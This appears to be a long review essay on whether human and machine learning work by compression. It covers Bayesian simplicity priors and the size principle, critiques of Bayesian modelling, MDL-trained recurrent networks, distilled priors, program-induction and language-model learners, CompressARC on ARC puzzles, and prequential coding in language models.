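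The difference is even clearer with rules. *Throwing out the Bayesian baby with the optimal bathwater* (Frank, 2013) discusses a study by Gerken in which infants heard three-syllable strings that began with a repeated syllable and always ended in "di". The infants later distinguished new strings with this repetition from strings without it only when the strings contained "di". They had apparently learned the narrower, more complicated rule, which requires "di" at the end, rather than the rule that allows any final syllable. If there are 16 syllables, naming "di" adds 4 bits to the rule. Each string then takes 4 bits instead of 8, because only the repeated syllable is left to specify. With one string, the two rules give equally long total descriptions, and with two, the narrower rule gives the shorter one.

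Endress disputed that people prefer more specific patterns. He played people human syllables in a pattern such as AAB, then let them choose between human syllables that broke the pattern and monkey calls that kept it. Most chose the human syllables. Frank replied that the kind of sound was a stronger cue than the pattern, so the size principle may still be one of several influences.

Some models of word learning do include a simplicity prior. Perfors, in *Bayesian inference in word learning*, describes one that learns many words at once and favours small vocabularies. The model also learns to favour one name per object, but this is due to the likelihood. If an object could be called a dax, a plim or a tref, each word has a one in three chance of being used, so recording the speaker's choice takes 1.6 bits, compared with none if the object has a single name.

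In part learning, the prediction disappears without the prior, which in effect penalizes each stored picture. Storing whole objects instead of parts takes two fewer pictures in the correlated condition (four instead of six) but ten more in the independent condition, where there are sixteen whole objects. People's ratings changed as this penalty predicts. However, each seen object was on four cards in the correlated condition and only one in the independent condition, so someone who just remembered the cards would also rate the seen objects higher in the correlated condition. That person should still have slightly preferred the seen objects in the independent condition. People showed no significant preference there, but most of those groups were small.

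In the balanced scene experiment, people chose ABC over EFG. A learner with no penalty for complexity, who stored every group that ever appeared, would do the same, because EFG never appeared without H. The choice therefore shows that people store whole groups, but not that they avoid storing needless ones. People's failure to recognise pairs inside larger groups is better evidence of a penalty, though it depends on an assumption about how people judge familiarity.

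The part-learning experiments and Feldman's amoeba experiments test a simplicity prior, each in combination with a particular code. The amoeba experiments come closest to a pure test, because every formula fits its species exactly and the formulas differ only in length. In the flower-bed task, an ideal observer with equal priors already favours the simpler shape, so the task tests the automatic penalty for complexity in the marginal likelihood. The experiments on embedded pairs test the same penalty. The experiments on single words test only Bayesian reweighting of hypotheses.

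### When any preference counts as a short code

Even clear evidence for a simplicity prior could mean little, because any prior can be rewritten as a code that gives the most probable hypothesis the shortest description. If people had found type VI amoebas the easiest to learn, a theorist could have given that species a one-bit code word and still concluded that people minimise description length. The claim is informative only if the theorist fixes the code on grounds other than the choices the claim is meant to explain.

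The frequencies of things in the world could determine the prior, but that is a different theory. As van der Helm explains in *Simplicity in perceptual organization*, the simplicity principle concerns internal efficiency, while the likelihood principle concerns whether people see what is really there. *Bayesian confusions surrounding simplicity and likelihood in perceptual organization* (2011) argues that people who call the two principles equivalent confuse subjective with objective probabilities. If a code makes a slanted ellipse 6 bits longer than one seen face-on, the matching prior makes it 64 times less probable. That number describes the observer's code. In the world, slanted ellipses might be ten times rarer or a thousand times rarer, and the only way to find out is to measure how often they occur.

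Feldman's *Bayes and the Simplicity Principle in Perception* gives a narrower equivalence between Bayesian inference and simplicity that does not depend on tailoring the prior. It assumes that all hypotheses are equally probable beforehand and that the observer has only qualitative information. Under these assumptions, choosing the most probable hypothesis is mathematically tied to a formal rule for choosing the simplest one. A theorist still has to decide which qualitative features the observer notices, though.

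Researchers can also measure people's priors on one task and test the resulting code on another. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, describe a way to do this with chains of people, in which each person learns from the previous person's answers. If learners are Bayesian, the answers should drift towards the prior they share. To see why, suppose each learner picks a hypothesis h with its posterior probability and produces data d from it for the next person. Once the hypotheses in the chain follow the prior, the next person's choices follow it too:

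Σ P(h|d) P(d) = P(h)

where the sum runs over all possible data. A researcher could convert priors measured in this way into code lengths and predict how many examples a new group of learners would need.

Even a good fit would leave open whether people find a hypothesis probable because its description is short, or whether the description is short only because the researcher derived its length from the probability. A code adds something to a list of priors when it builds long descriptions out of a few basic symbols. A table with a separate prior for each of Feldman's 41 types of concept could have fitted any result, but he used the same three operations to set all 41 description lengths, which left little room to adjust any one of them.

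### Priors chosen after the fact

The psychologists Bowers and Davis make a broader version of this complaint in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012). They argue that modellers can change priors, likelihoods and goals until almost any behaviour looks close to optimal.

In one of their cases, objects seen in low contrast often appear to move more slowly than they do. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson explained this in 2002 with a prior that favours slow movement and has more influence when the evidence is poor. They acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for the prior. Later experiments found that fast objects can appear to move even faster in low contrast. Stocker and Simoncelli replied that the model could fit such a result with a prior that rises again at high speeds.

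The models of words and objects contain milder adjustments. Xu and Tenenbaum multiplied the priors of three everyday categories by ten after the original model applied words to too few objects. Austerweil and Griffiths changed their prior on pictures after the first prior produced features with holes. Both changes are reasonable, but neither followed from Bayes' rule.

The problem is also mathematical. Speekenbrink and Shanks (2011), in *Is everyone Bayes?*, argue that without constraints on priors, any behaviour fits some Bayesian agent. For example, someone who sees a coin land heads five times in a row and bets on tails every time could have a prior over sequences in which tails always has a 90% chance of coming next. Seeing more heads would never change this belief, because the prior gives no weight to the possibility that the coin favours heads. In MDL terms, the person has a code that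 uses 3.3 bits for each head and 0.15 bits for each tail.

Griffiths and colleagues reply that critics confuse models with frameworks. A particular Bayesian model can fail a test, but a framework such as Bayesian modelling or neural networks can only be more or less useful. They also don't think Bayesian models are unusually flexible. When someone builds a neural network, their choices of structure, learning procedure and training examples also act as assumptions about what is probable, but Bayesian modellers have to state their assumptions openly.

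People recognise common words faster, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of a word's frequency. Griffiths and colleagues point out that many network models include the logarithm only because it fits, while Norris's Bayesian model of reading derives it by treating frequency as a prior. Bowers and Davis object that Norris also lets the age at which people learned a word affect its prior, and that he and Kinoshita use the prior to explain the effect of briefly flashing the word beforehand. The prior therefore explains each new influence on reading speed only after someone has discovered it.

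The distinction between models and frameworks is fair, but if a failed model doesn't count against the idea that people compress, a successful one can't count for much in its favour. The balanced scene experiment supports a particular kind of chunk learner over a particular associative learner, but it gives little support to a general law that people seek short descriptions.

### Tasks and assumptions that suit the model

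Marcus and Davis (2013), in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?*, add that researchers may report the tasks on which people do well and overlook similar tasks on which they don't. (This is the computer scientist Ernest Davis, not Bowers's co-author Colin Davis.) Battaglia and colleagues had found that people judge whether a tower of blocks will fall much as if they were applying Newton's laws to slightly imprecise estimates of the blocks' positions. Marcus and Davis applied the same model to weights on a balance beam, which involve the same physics. The model predicted that people would always be right in a wide range of cases, but children and many adults make systematic errors, such as counting the weights and ignoring how far they are from the pivot.

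Another of Marcus and Davis's examples involves the size principle. Griffiths and Tenenbaum told people that a friend's favourite line of poetry was, for example, the fifth line of a poem, and asked how long the poem was. Their model gave every line an equal chance of being the favourite, 1 in 10 for a ten-line poem and 1 in 100 for a hundred-line poem. Marcus and Davis checked a collection of favourite passages and found that most were first or last lines, with last lines about twice as common as first. A model based on these frequencies would have made quite different predictions, so the original model's match to people's answers doesn't show that people reasoned optimally.

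A model's fit also depends on the rule that turns beliefs into answers. Suppose a speaker wants to pick out a blue circle, and "blue" fits two of the objects while "circle" fits only one. Frank and Goodman's model assumes that speakers choose words in proportion to how specific they are, so they say "circle" two thirds of the time. A speaker who always used the most specific word would say "circle" every time, and a model that assumed this would have fitted people's answers much worse.

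Goodman, Frank and colleagues (2015) defended the approach in *Relevant and Robust*. In *Still searching for principles*, Marcus and Davis accept one point in its favour, that this line of work on communication has used the same kind of choice rule throughout. But they note that other Bayesian studies use the most probable answer, the median, or an answer drawn at random in proportion to its probability, and that no general principle determines which. They also re-examined a Bayesian model of how infants reason about squeaky toys. The model had four hypotheses, but Marcus and Davis counted 43 that seemed about equally plausible, and more than 7,500 equally well-motivated models that a theorist could have built.

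The best protection against this freedom in choosing a model is a prediction that holds across many of the possible models. For example, under almost any prior that allows both "dog" and "Dalmatian", the size principle predicts that learners will narrow a word's meaning after seeing it applied to three Dalmatians. The exact percentages depend more on the choice of model, and the narrowing itself no longer follows if learners assume that the examples were not drawn from the word's meaning.

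### Description without optimality

Griffiths and colleagues say they rarely want to show that people are optimal. They compare people with an ideal solution to explain what a behaviour is for. If the two match, people may behave that way because it solves the problem. Bowers and Davis (2012) replied that such an analysis has to assume near-optimal behaviour before it can begin, and that in practice researchers also treat a good fit as evidence of optimality.

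Frank concedes more, comparing a Bayesian model to a linear regression, which analysts use every day without concluding that they have discovered a linear process. He thinks it is almost impossible to establish that people are optimal, because a researcher would have to show that no other kind of model could fit the data without making the same assumptions. He adds that his own models of how people find words in continuous speech fit people's behaviour very poorly unless he gives the models severe memory limits. *Descriptive vs. optimal bayesian modeling* (2015) discusses a similar proposal by Tauber, Navarro, Perfors and Steyvers, who would drop the claim of optimality and keep Bayesian models as descriptions of what people believe.

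This position is easier to defend, but it changes what a good fit can show about compression. If a researcher estimates the prior from people's answers, the matching code describes which hypotheses people favour but doesn't explain why they favour them. To explain this, the researcher would need a reason to expect that particular code, such as evidence that it suits the learner's surroundings or that people use the same basic operations elsewhere.

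### The cost of exact inference

A Bayesian learner with many hypotheses also faces an enormous calculation. Griffiths and colleagues give the example of smell. People can recognise between 1,000 and 10,000 odours. If any combination of just 1,000 odours might be present, the number of possible combinations has 302 digits. Nobody on either side of the debate thinks the brain compares them all.

One answer is that people draw a few samples from the posterior instead of computing all of it. In the two-shape example, the chunk has a posterior probability of 80% after eight scenes. If that figure is right, a learner who always chooses the chunk will be correct 80% of the time. A learner who draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, will be correct 68% of the time, and one who draws three and takes the majority will be correct 74% of the time. When drawing samples takes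 a lot of time or effort and mistakes matter little, stopping after one can be sensible. Vul and colleagues used this argument to explain why people often spread their choices over several options when always picking the most probable one would work better.

Simple processes can produce such samples. In a model by Shi and colleagues, people store examples of past events and recall those most similar to what they see now. The stored examples act as samples from the prior, and similarity acts as the likelihood. In another method, the learner keeps the current hypothesis while it works and changes it when it fails. This resembles Caplan's learner, who keeps one meaning of a word until something contradicts it. But sampling is a solution only if the learner can draw at least roughly the right samples without much computation.

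A learner who samples is also not strictly minimising description length. After eight scenes, the description that uses the chunk is 2 bits shorter than the alternative. A strict minimiser would always choose it, but a learner who draws one sample would choose the longer description one time in five. Griffiths and colleagues cite two studies, one on everyday predictions and one on category rules, in which the spread of people's answers resembled the posterior. If people do sample, they favour the shorter description but sometimes choose the longer one, even when they know both.

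Bowers and Davis consider an explanation distinctively Bayesian only if the mind stores priors, computes likelihoods and multiplies them for at least some of the alternatives. Griffiths and colleagues doubt that many researchers believe this. In their view, an algorithm can approximate Bayesian inference without having anything Bayesian about it, just as a theory of aerodynamics doesn't describe a bird's muscles. The psychologists Xue and Rahnev want to test directly whether the mind uses explicitly Bayesian steps. They add that repeated failures would show that computational-level models describe an ideal or an abstract pattern rather than the algorithm itself, but would not refute those models.

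The approximations could still affect how simple people's descriptions are. A person with a small memory may form chunks because they can't hold anything else in memory. That person would produce short descriptions even without a prior that favours them.

### From people to machines

Griffiths and colleagues imagine a time when scientists know every process in the human brain. They think three questions would still be open: why people have these particular mechanisms, whether a simple theory can unify and explain them, and whether some principles would let computers behave similarly without copying them. They hope that Bayesian analysis will reveal laws that hold for intelligent organisms "of any kind, anywhere in the universe". Compression is a candidate for such a law, and the argument for extending it from people to machines has three premises and a conclusion:

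1. Generalising from sparse data is the same problem for every learner.
2. Compression solves this problem well.
3. People approximate that solution.
4. Machines that learn well will therefore compress, or at least should.

Every learner has to choose among hypotheses that fit the data equally well, but a child and a machine with different assumptions and goals may still face different problems. Griffiths and colleagues insist that nobody can define an optimal solution without specifying the problem, and that a learner's own assumptions are part of the problem. The data differ too. An adult may pick out three Dalmatians to teach a child a word, and the size principle depends on that choice, but a machine that learns from text collected in bulk has no teacher choosing its examples.

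The amount of data matters as well. In the two-shape example, a learner whose code needs 60 bits to state the chunk does not discover it until the sixtieth scene. That delay could be serious for a child but trivial for a machine trained on a million scenes. But even a huge data set may contain very few examples of a rare word or an unusual combination of objects, and to learn those the machine needs a strong preference, as a child does.

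The best theoretical support for learning by compression comes from Solomonoff's universal prior. If a computable process generates the data, a learner who predicts with this prior makes a limited total amount of avoidable error, however long the sequence. The limit depends on the length of the shortest program for the process, and changing the programming language can add the length of a translator. But no machine can compute these predictions exactly. A practical learner has to use a restricted code and a limited search, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the shortest description it finds will predict well. With little computing time, the learner may do better with a longer description that is easier to find and use.

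It is also unclear what a learner should compress. Chater and Vitányi describe the mind's goal as coding data so that some computable process can recover them, and they set aside codes that discard information. But a learner may need to discard most of what it receives and keep only the details that matter for its task, as a coffee drinker does when dividing the breakfast machine into parts. Description length alone can't identify those details.

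The evidence that people approximate Bayesian learning with a simplicity prior is narrower than the number of successful Bayesian models suggests. Some of those models don't test a simplicity prior, and simpler mechanisms can reproduce several of the results. In the flower-bed task, people also gave some kinds of simplicity far more weight than others, though there is no obvious mathematical reason to do so.

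Xu and Tenenbaum's model relies mostly on the short list of candidate meanings built into it. If people learn in a similar way, a machine that copied only their preference for short descriptions might gain very little.

But learners may acquire some of that knowledge. Perfors describes hierarchical Bayesian models, which learn about kinds of hypotheses as well as particular ones. After learning that balls are round and cups are cup-shaped, such a model can infer that objects with the same name usually have the same shape, and it then needs fewer examples to learn the next word. The model still has to start, however, with shape, colour and texture as the kinds of property that might matter.

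If the first two premises are true, machines should compress whether or not people do. Human learning would only add evidence that a physical learner with limited resources can come close to the ideal. The prediction that successful machines *will* compress also assumes either that learning well requires compression or that the way people build machines steers them towards it. Evidence from a single species can't establish either assumption, especially if people form chunks partly because their memories are small, since a machine that can store every scene has less need to form them.

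On the sampling account, however, greater computing power should let a learner draw more samples and so choose the most probable hypothesis more often. If machines approximate Bayesian inference, those with more power than people should then choose the shortest description more reliably. But a machine could also use the extra power to store and search more examples, and the argument from human learning doesn't show which it would do.

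## Machines built to learn by compression

Training a neural network usually means adjusting its weights until it predicts the training data well. In terms of a two-part code, this shortens the description of the data, L(D|H), but does not account for the length of the network's description, L(H). Some researchers have added this second term, or have given a machine an explicit prior that favours short hypotheses. Their experiments test whether such machines learn better than others and, in a few cases, whether their learning is more like people's.

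### Networks with short descriptions

Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked with formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. The language aⁿbⁿ, for example, contains every string of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab and aaabbb. A network reads a string one symbol at a time and predicts the next symbol, so it has to count to predict correctly where the string ends.

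For each unit in a network, the code gives the function that turns the unit's total input into its output, then the unit's outgoing connections and their weights. Simple functions take few bits. Passing on the input unchanged takes none, while a function that jumps from 0 to 1 takes 8. Each weight is written as a fraction, with separate codes for the sign, the numerator and the denominator. The weight 0.1, or 1/10, takes about 12 bits, while the smaller weight 0.02234, or 1,117/50,000, takes about 57.

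Gradient descent, the usual training method, can't minimise this kind of length because it changes weights in tiny steps, while the length of the fraction that encodes a weight jumps up and down as the weight changes. Lan and colleagues instead used a genetic algorithm with a population of 125,000 networks, which ran for 25,000 generations. At each step it compared two networks, dropped the one with the longer total description and replaced it with an altered copy of the other, which might have an extra unit or a different weight.

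The network trained on 100 strings with at most 14 a's correctly predicted every predictable symbol in strings with up to about 1,000 a's. With 500 training strings, the search found a network small enough for Lan and colleagues to prove it correct for any number of a's. One hidden unit adds 1 for each a and subtracts 1 for each b, and the network predicts the end of the string when the count returns to zero.

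For comparison, they trained 84 versions of standard recurrent networks. The best one scored 99.8% on the predictable symbols, but a network that got every b right and always missed the end of the string would score about the same, because the average test string had more than 500 b's. With 500 training strings, the best standard network needed 0.51 bits per symbol to describe the test strings, compared with 0.26 for the MDL network, which is the lowest possible average.

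The method failed on a language of correctly nested round and square brackets. The best network the search found gave a total description of 148,497 bits. Lan and colleagues had built a correct network by hand that gave a shorter one, at 147,804 bits, but the search didn't find it. Chater and Vitányi pointed out that human learners may face the same problem.

### Penalties on weights

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, included a correct network in the starting population and checked whether the search kept it, to separate the effect of the objective from that of the search. They cited the experiments on scenes and word learning as evidence that people learn in line with MDL, but did not compare their networks with people.

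Their main comparison was with two standard penalties that discourage large weights. The L1 penalty adds up the sizes of the weights, and the L2 penalty adds up their squares. Neither measures how much information a weight contains, so a network can store details of its training data in small weights with many digits. The table shows the percentage by which each final network's description of the test strings was longer than the theoretical minimum.

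| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Nested brackets, one kind | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Nested brackets, two kinds | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Nested sums | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| A fragment of English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

These figures make the other methods look better than they are, because Abudy and colleagues replaced zero probabilities with tiny ones to get finite scores. Of the 18 networks that the search chose without MDL, 16 gave zero probability to a symbol that then occurred, which makes the description infinitely long. One of the six MDL networks did the same.

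For aⁿbⁿ, the network with the L1 penalty described the training strings in 34 fewer bits than the correct network, because it had fitted accidents of the sample. But the network itself took 460 bits to describe, compared with 139 for the correct one. The correct network is therefore better under MDL, which minimizes the sum of the two lengths.

MDL didn't always keep a correct network, though. With two kinds of brackets, it settled on a slightly wrong network of 327 bits, although a correct one of 490 bits existed. The wrong network needed only 9 more bits to encode the training strings, so its total description was shorter. An MDL learner should make this choice when there are too few data for the full rule to save more bits than it adds to the network.

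Abudy and colleagues also started with correct networks for the first three languages and trained them by gradient descent. The weights drifted away from the correct solution with either penalty and with none, though mostly by small amounts. The researchers tried only one strength for each penalty. Lan, Chemla and Katzir had earlier found the same problem in LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, trained on aⁿbⁿ (*Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, 2024).

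The amount of computation the genetic search needs is a serious obstacle. Each run used 252 processor cores for up to two days to improve networks that were tiny by modern standards, while the gradient descent experiments took less than an hour on a personal computer. Abudy and colleagues suggest that MDL might also help transformers, the networks behind most language models, but they did not test this.

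### Passing on a prior through training

McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, wanted to give a network a simplicity prior while still training it by gradient descent. They started from a Bayesian model by Yang and Piantadosi that builds formal languages from a few basic operations and gives more probability to languages that need fewer operations. They drew many languages from this prior. For each one, they trained a copy of an LSTM on some of its strings, tested the copy on others, and adjusted the original network's starting weights so that a new copy would learn that language better.

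They then tested the network on 56 languages that they had kept out of this process. It learned from few examples almost as well as the Bayesian model, while a standard LSTM needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian model to reach the same level. The network took at most two and a half minutes to learn a language, and the Bayesian model took between a minute and a week.

Unlike the Bayesian model, the network can handle ordinary English. McCoy and Griffiths trained it on 8.5 million words that parents had said to their children and measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. The network reached 19.67, compared with 19.75 for a standard LSTM, a difference of only 0.006 bits per word. The special starting weights helped more when data were scarce. With one thirty-second of the text, they lowered a small network's perplexity from 57.4 to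 51.2, a difference of 0.17 bits per word. With the full text, the network was also better than the standard LSTM at sentences with several nested phrases.

But the network may not have acquired a simplicity prior. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, prepared networks on 5,000 languages, using mainly simple languages for some networks and mainly more complex ones for others. If the method passed on a simplicity prior, the second group should have generalised worse, but the two groups did equally well. Preparing a network on a single language such as aⁿbⁿcⁿ could help as much as using all 5,000.

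Goodale and colleagues conclude that the networks learn useful mechanisms, such as counting, rather than a preference for simple languages. They found no benefit in GRUs, a related type of network that can't learn to count in the same way, which supports this conclusion. They didn't look inside the LSTMs for counters, so the evidence for counting is indirect. The comparison between simple and complex training languages is stronger evidence against a simplicity prior.

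*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors…"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) adds that the prior shapes only the network's starting weights and plays no explicit part in later training. McCoy and Griffiths stopped training on each small sample after 6 to 15 passes. When Well and colleagues continued for about 50 passes, the network began to fit chance patterns in the sample. A learner with a real simplicity prior should resist this however long it trains.

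Stopping training early could itself count as a kind of prior, since it favours hypotheses close to the starting weights. Well and colleagues object that the mathematical argument for this view assumes a much simpler kind of model, and that nobody has shown that the implied prior matches the one McCoy and Griffiths wanted to pass on.

They also criticise the original test, which used only the 25 most frequent strings of each language. The network scored perfectly on aⁿbⁿ by this measure after 1,000 or more training strings, but it could not count beyond 45 even after 100,000. Strings longer than that are so rare in this language that an ordinary sample would almost never contain one. The network also had trouble with shorter strings, as shown by its average loss, which was 8% above the minimum when each string was weighted by its frequency. The MDL network of Lan and colleagues learned to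 count without limit from far fewer strings.

People can also lose count in a long string. Abudy and colleagues argue that such errors often come from limited attention or memory, and that people who know the rule can still apply it correctly when they work carefully. The distilled network's errors seem to come instead from the rule it learned.

### Programs as hypotheses

The work on formal languages gives little evidence about whether these machines learn as people do. Researchers who represent hypotheses as programs have compared machines with people more often. In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015), Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum treated a handwritten character as a program for drawing it. The model of alien figures by Zhou and colleagues belongs to the same tradition. Ellis describes the general method in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via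 Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023). The modeller designs a small programming language for the domain, and the learner uses Bayes' rule to find probable programs in it.

Choosing the language is difficult because a narrow one may be unable to express the right concept, while a broad one allows too many programs to search. A system called DreamCoder partly solves this by adding to its language as it learns, much as people build up a vocabulary of parts. It also trains a neural network to suggest promising programs. But it still starts from a language that someone designed for the task.

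Ellis replaced the designed language with English. A large language model takes the examples and generates possible rules, such as "powers of two". Another model translates each rule into computer code that checks the rule against the data. The learner weights the rules using Bayes' rule and averages over them to make predictions.

He first applied this to a game in which people see a few numbers and judge which others belong to the same set. The likelihood of a number X that fits concept C is

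P(X|C) = (1 − ε) / |C| + ε / 100

where |C| is how many numbers from 1 to 100 the concept covers, and ε allows for occasional exceptions. This is the size principle again. If ε is small, the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 favour "powers of two" over "even numbers" by about 2,600 to 1, because there are seven powers of two in the range and 50 even numbers.

With 50 to 100 proposals, Ellis's model closely matched the average ratings of eight people. DreamCoder matched them less well with 10,000 hypotheses, and GPT-4 on its own gave quite different answers. Ellis's model fitted people's judgements worse when it used code instead of English to express its hypotheses and set their priors. The description language also affected how well the models fitted people's judgements in the studies of amoebas and spaceships.

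A second test used 112 logical concepts, such as "the largest blue shape", and data from 1,596 people who had learned them from repeated feedback. The model explained 81% of the variance in people's answers and came within 3% of their accuracy. It fitted slightly better than a conventional program learner that had 28 hand-picked basic operations and had made about a billion search steps. That learner couldn't express "shapes with the least common colour". New participants mastered this concept after three rounds of feedback, and Ellis's model did so after four.

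These results depended on a prior that Ellis estimated from people's judgements. Without that adjustment, the model fitted the logical concepts much worse, because it was too sensitive to the wording of a rule. The fit therefore shows that people's preferences can be expressed as a prior over English sentences, but gives little evidence that people prefer the shortest sentence.

*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing that idea by using a prior that favours short English descriptions. Its model keeps a small set of hypotheses and revises some of them as each new example arrives. The paper compared the model with people on 250 rules for transforming lists of numbers. The model was far better than a specially designed program learner at predicting which rules people found hard, even though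 it used only five proposals at a time and the program learner could search up to 500,000 programs for each new example.

The model also reproduced an effect that exact Bayesian inference can't explain. People who see the numbers 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36 and 39 in that order tend to keep thinking of numbers around 30. If 31 comes near the end, they settle on multiples of three and ignore the exception. Bayes' rule multiplies the same likelihoods in either case, so the order shouldn't change the result. But order does affect a learner that keeps only a few hypotheses, because the early examples determine which ones it keeps.

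People relied even more on the early examples when they had to remember other numbers at the same time, and the model did the same when the researchers cut its hypotheses from 70 to 20. In another task, players build arrangements of shapes to discover a hidden rule. Giving the model more computing power in this task made it match people better at first and then worse, so a more exact search for the best hypothesis can make a machine less like a person.

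It is harder to say how much of this success comes from compression. With five proposals, the language model rules out most of the possibilities. It has learned from an enormous amount of human writing and tends to suggest ideas that people find natural. As in Xu and Tenenbaum's model of word learning, success may depend more on a good list of candidates than on the preference for short ones.

### Compressing one puzzle at a time

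A stricter test would remove the knowledge that comes from human writing. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019, is suitable for this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid.

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, built a network called CompressARC that starts from random weights and is trained only on the puzzle it has to solve. They start from the idea of finding the shortest program that prints the whole puzzle, including the missing answer. The program must print the known grids correctly but can print anything for the answer. If one rule explains all the example pairs, the shortest program should use that rule for the answer too, since any other answer would need extra instructions.

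Searching all programs is impossible, so Liao and Gu fixed the program's general form. It feeds a set of random numbers z into a network, which gives a probability for each colour in each cell, and then corrects any errors in the known grids. Gradient descent minimises

KL(N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, I)) + cross-entropy of the known grids

The first term measures how far the learned distribution of z, with mean μ and spread Σ, departs from random noise. It is roughly the number of bits needed to specify a suitable z. The second term is the number of bits needed to correct the network's output on the known grids. The missing grid adds no bits, so the network fills it in using whatever pattern it has found in the others.

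In one puzzle, the colour of each box depends on which side of the grid the box is on. After training, only four of the 18 parts of z still contained any information. They recorded where the dividing lines were and which colour went with which direction, much as a person might summarise the rule.

CompressARC solved 20% of the puzzles in the public evaluation set and 34.75% of those in the easier training set, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle. The table compares it with other systems on the first version of the test, ARC-AGI-1, though not all of them were tested on the same set of puzzles.

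| System | What it learned from | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Standard image network (U-Net) | The puzzle itself | 0.75% |
| CompressARC | The puzzle itself | 20% |
| Brute-force search for rules | Nothing | 40% |
| Hierarchical reasoning model | Other ARC puzzles | 40.3% |
| OpenAI's o3 | Internet-scale data | 87.5% |

Human testers scored 97% and 98% on ARC-AGI-1, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report of the competition based on the test. But they had a lifetime of experience with objects, shapes and counting, so they weren't learning from the puzzles alone.

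CompressARC had some of that experience built in. Liao and Gu designed the network to work the same way when a puzzle is rotated or its colours are swapped, and gave it operations such as shifting a pattern by one cell. They used the training puzzles to guide this design. The comparison with the U-Net therefore can't show how much of the improvement comes from compression and how much from the design.

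The objective isn't a complete description length either. Liao and Gu leave out the bits needed to encode the network's 76,000 weights because they reason that specifying z and the corrections takes up most of the program. But a plain code like the one in *MADIL* (2025), another MDL system for ARC, uses log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, for each cell. Eight 10 × 10 grids then take about 2,700 bits, while the weights would take nearly 30 times as much even at one bit each. CompressARC must therefore rely partly on its design and training method to prevent the weights from memorising the puzzle.

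Some systems measure the full description length. *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* (2023) adds up the bits needed for a model of the puzzle, the details of each grid that the model leaves open, and any cells that are still wrong. But the researchers have to design the modeling language by hand.

CompressARC did much worse on the harder ARC-AGI-2, solving about 4% of the puzzles according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with games whose rules players have to discover, and scores systems by how few actions they need compared with people. The best of the leading models scored 0.51% at release, compared with 100% for people.

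By July, a system called Tycho had scored 100 on the 25 public games. It lets a general-purpose model, Claude Opus 5, delegate writing and testing a program that predicts how the game will behave, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. *Tycho* (Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since matched that score, completing all 183 levels in 6,147 actions. Both results depend on large models already trained on vast amounts of data, so they don't show how far compression could take a machine that starts with a single puzzle, as CompressARC does.

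## Simplicity preferences in ordinary neural networks and language models

Neural networks trained only to predict or classify, including large language models, may still generalise as a compressor would. This could happen because prediction is a form of compression or because the networks' structure favours simple answers.

### Prediction as compression

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Training reduces the model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the logarithm is base 2, the loss is the number of bits this token takes in the code that matches the model's predictions. The losses over a whole text therefore add up to the text's length in that code.

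The model changes as it learns, so the code has to change with it. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, explain how a method called prequential coding handles this. A sender encodes each item with a model trained on all the earlier items. The receiver, who has already decoded those items, trains an identical model and uses it to decode the next one. If p_i is the model after i items, the length of the code for N items is

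L(D) = Σ −log₂ p_i(d_{i+1})

where the sum runs from i = 0 to N − 1.

The earlier example of a shape that appears in six of ten scenes shows how this relates to the marginal likelihood. If the shape has appeared in k of the n scenes so far, the learner predicts that it will appear in the next one with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). This rule follows from treating all rates of appearance as equally probable beforehand. The code takes 11.2 bits regardless of the order of the scenes, matching the marginal likelihood of 1 in 2,310. Someone who knew the best-fitting rate in advance would need 9.7 bits, so learning the rate adds 1.5 bits.

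*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) measures the complexity of a trained network by adding up the extra bits the learner uses on the way to its final model. By this measure, a model is simple if the learner reaches it after few examples.

Prequential coding never transmits the network's weights, because the receiver recreates them by training. Even a network with billions of weights can therefore provide a short code for its training data, as long as the training program is short. But anyone using the trained network on a new file, without repeating the training, needs the weights. At 16 bits each, seven billion weights take up 14 gigabytes, so using them to shrink a one-gigabyte file by 90% saves nothing overall. Elmoznino and colleagues point out that two earlier papers did not count the size of the weights when they claimed that trained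 models compress better than ordinary programs such as gzip.

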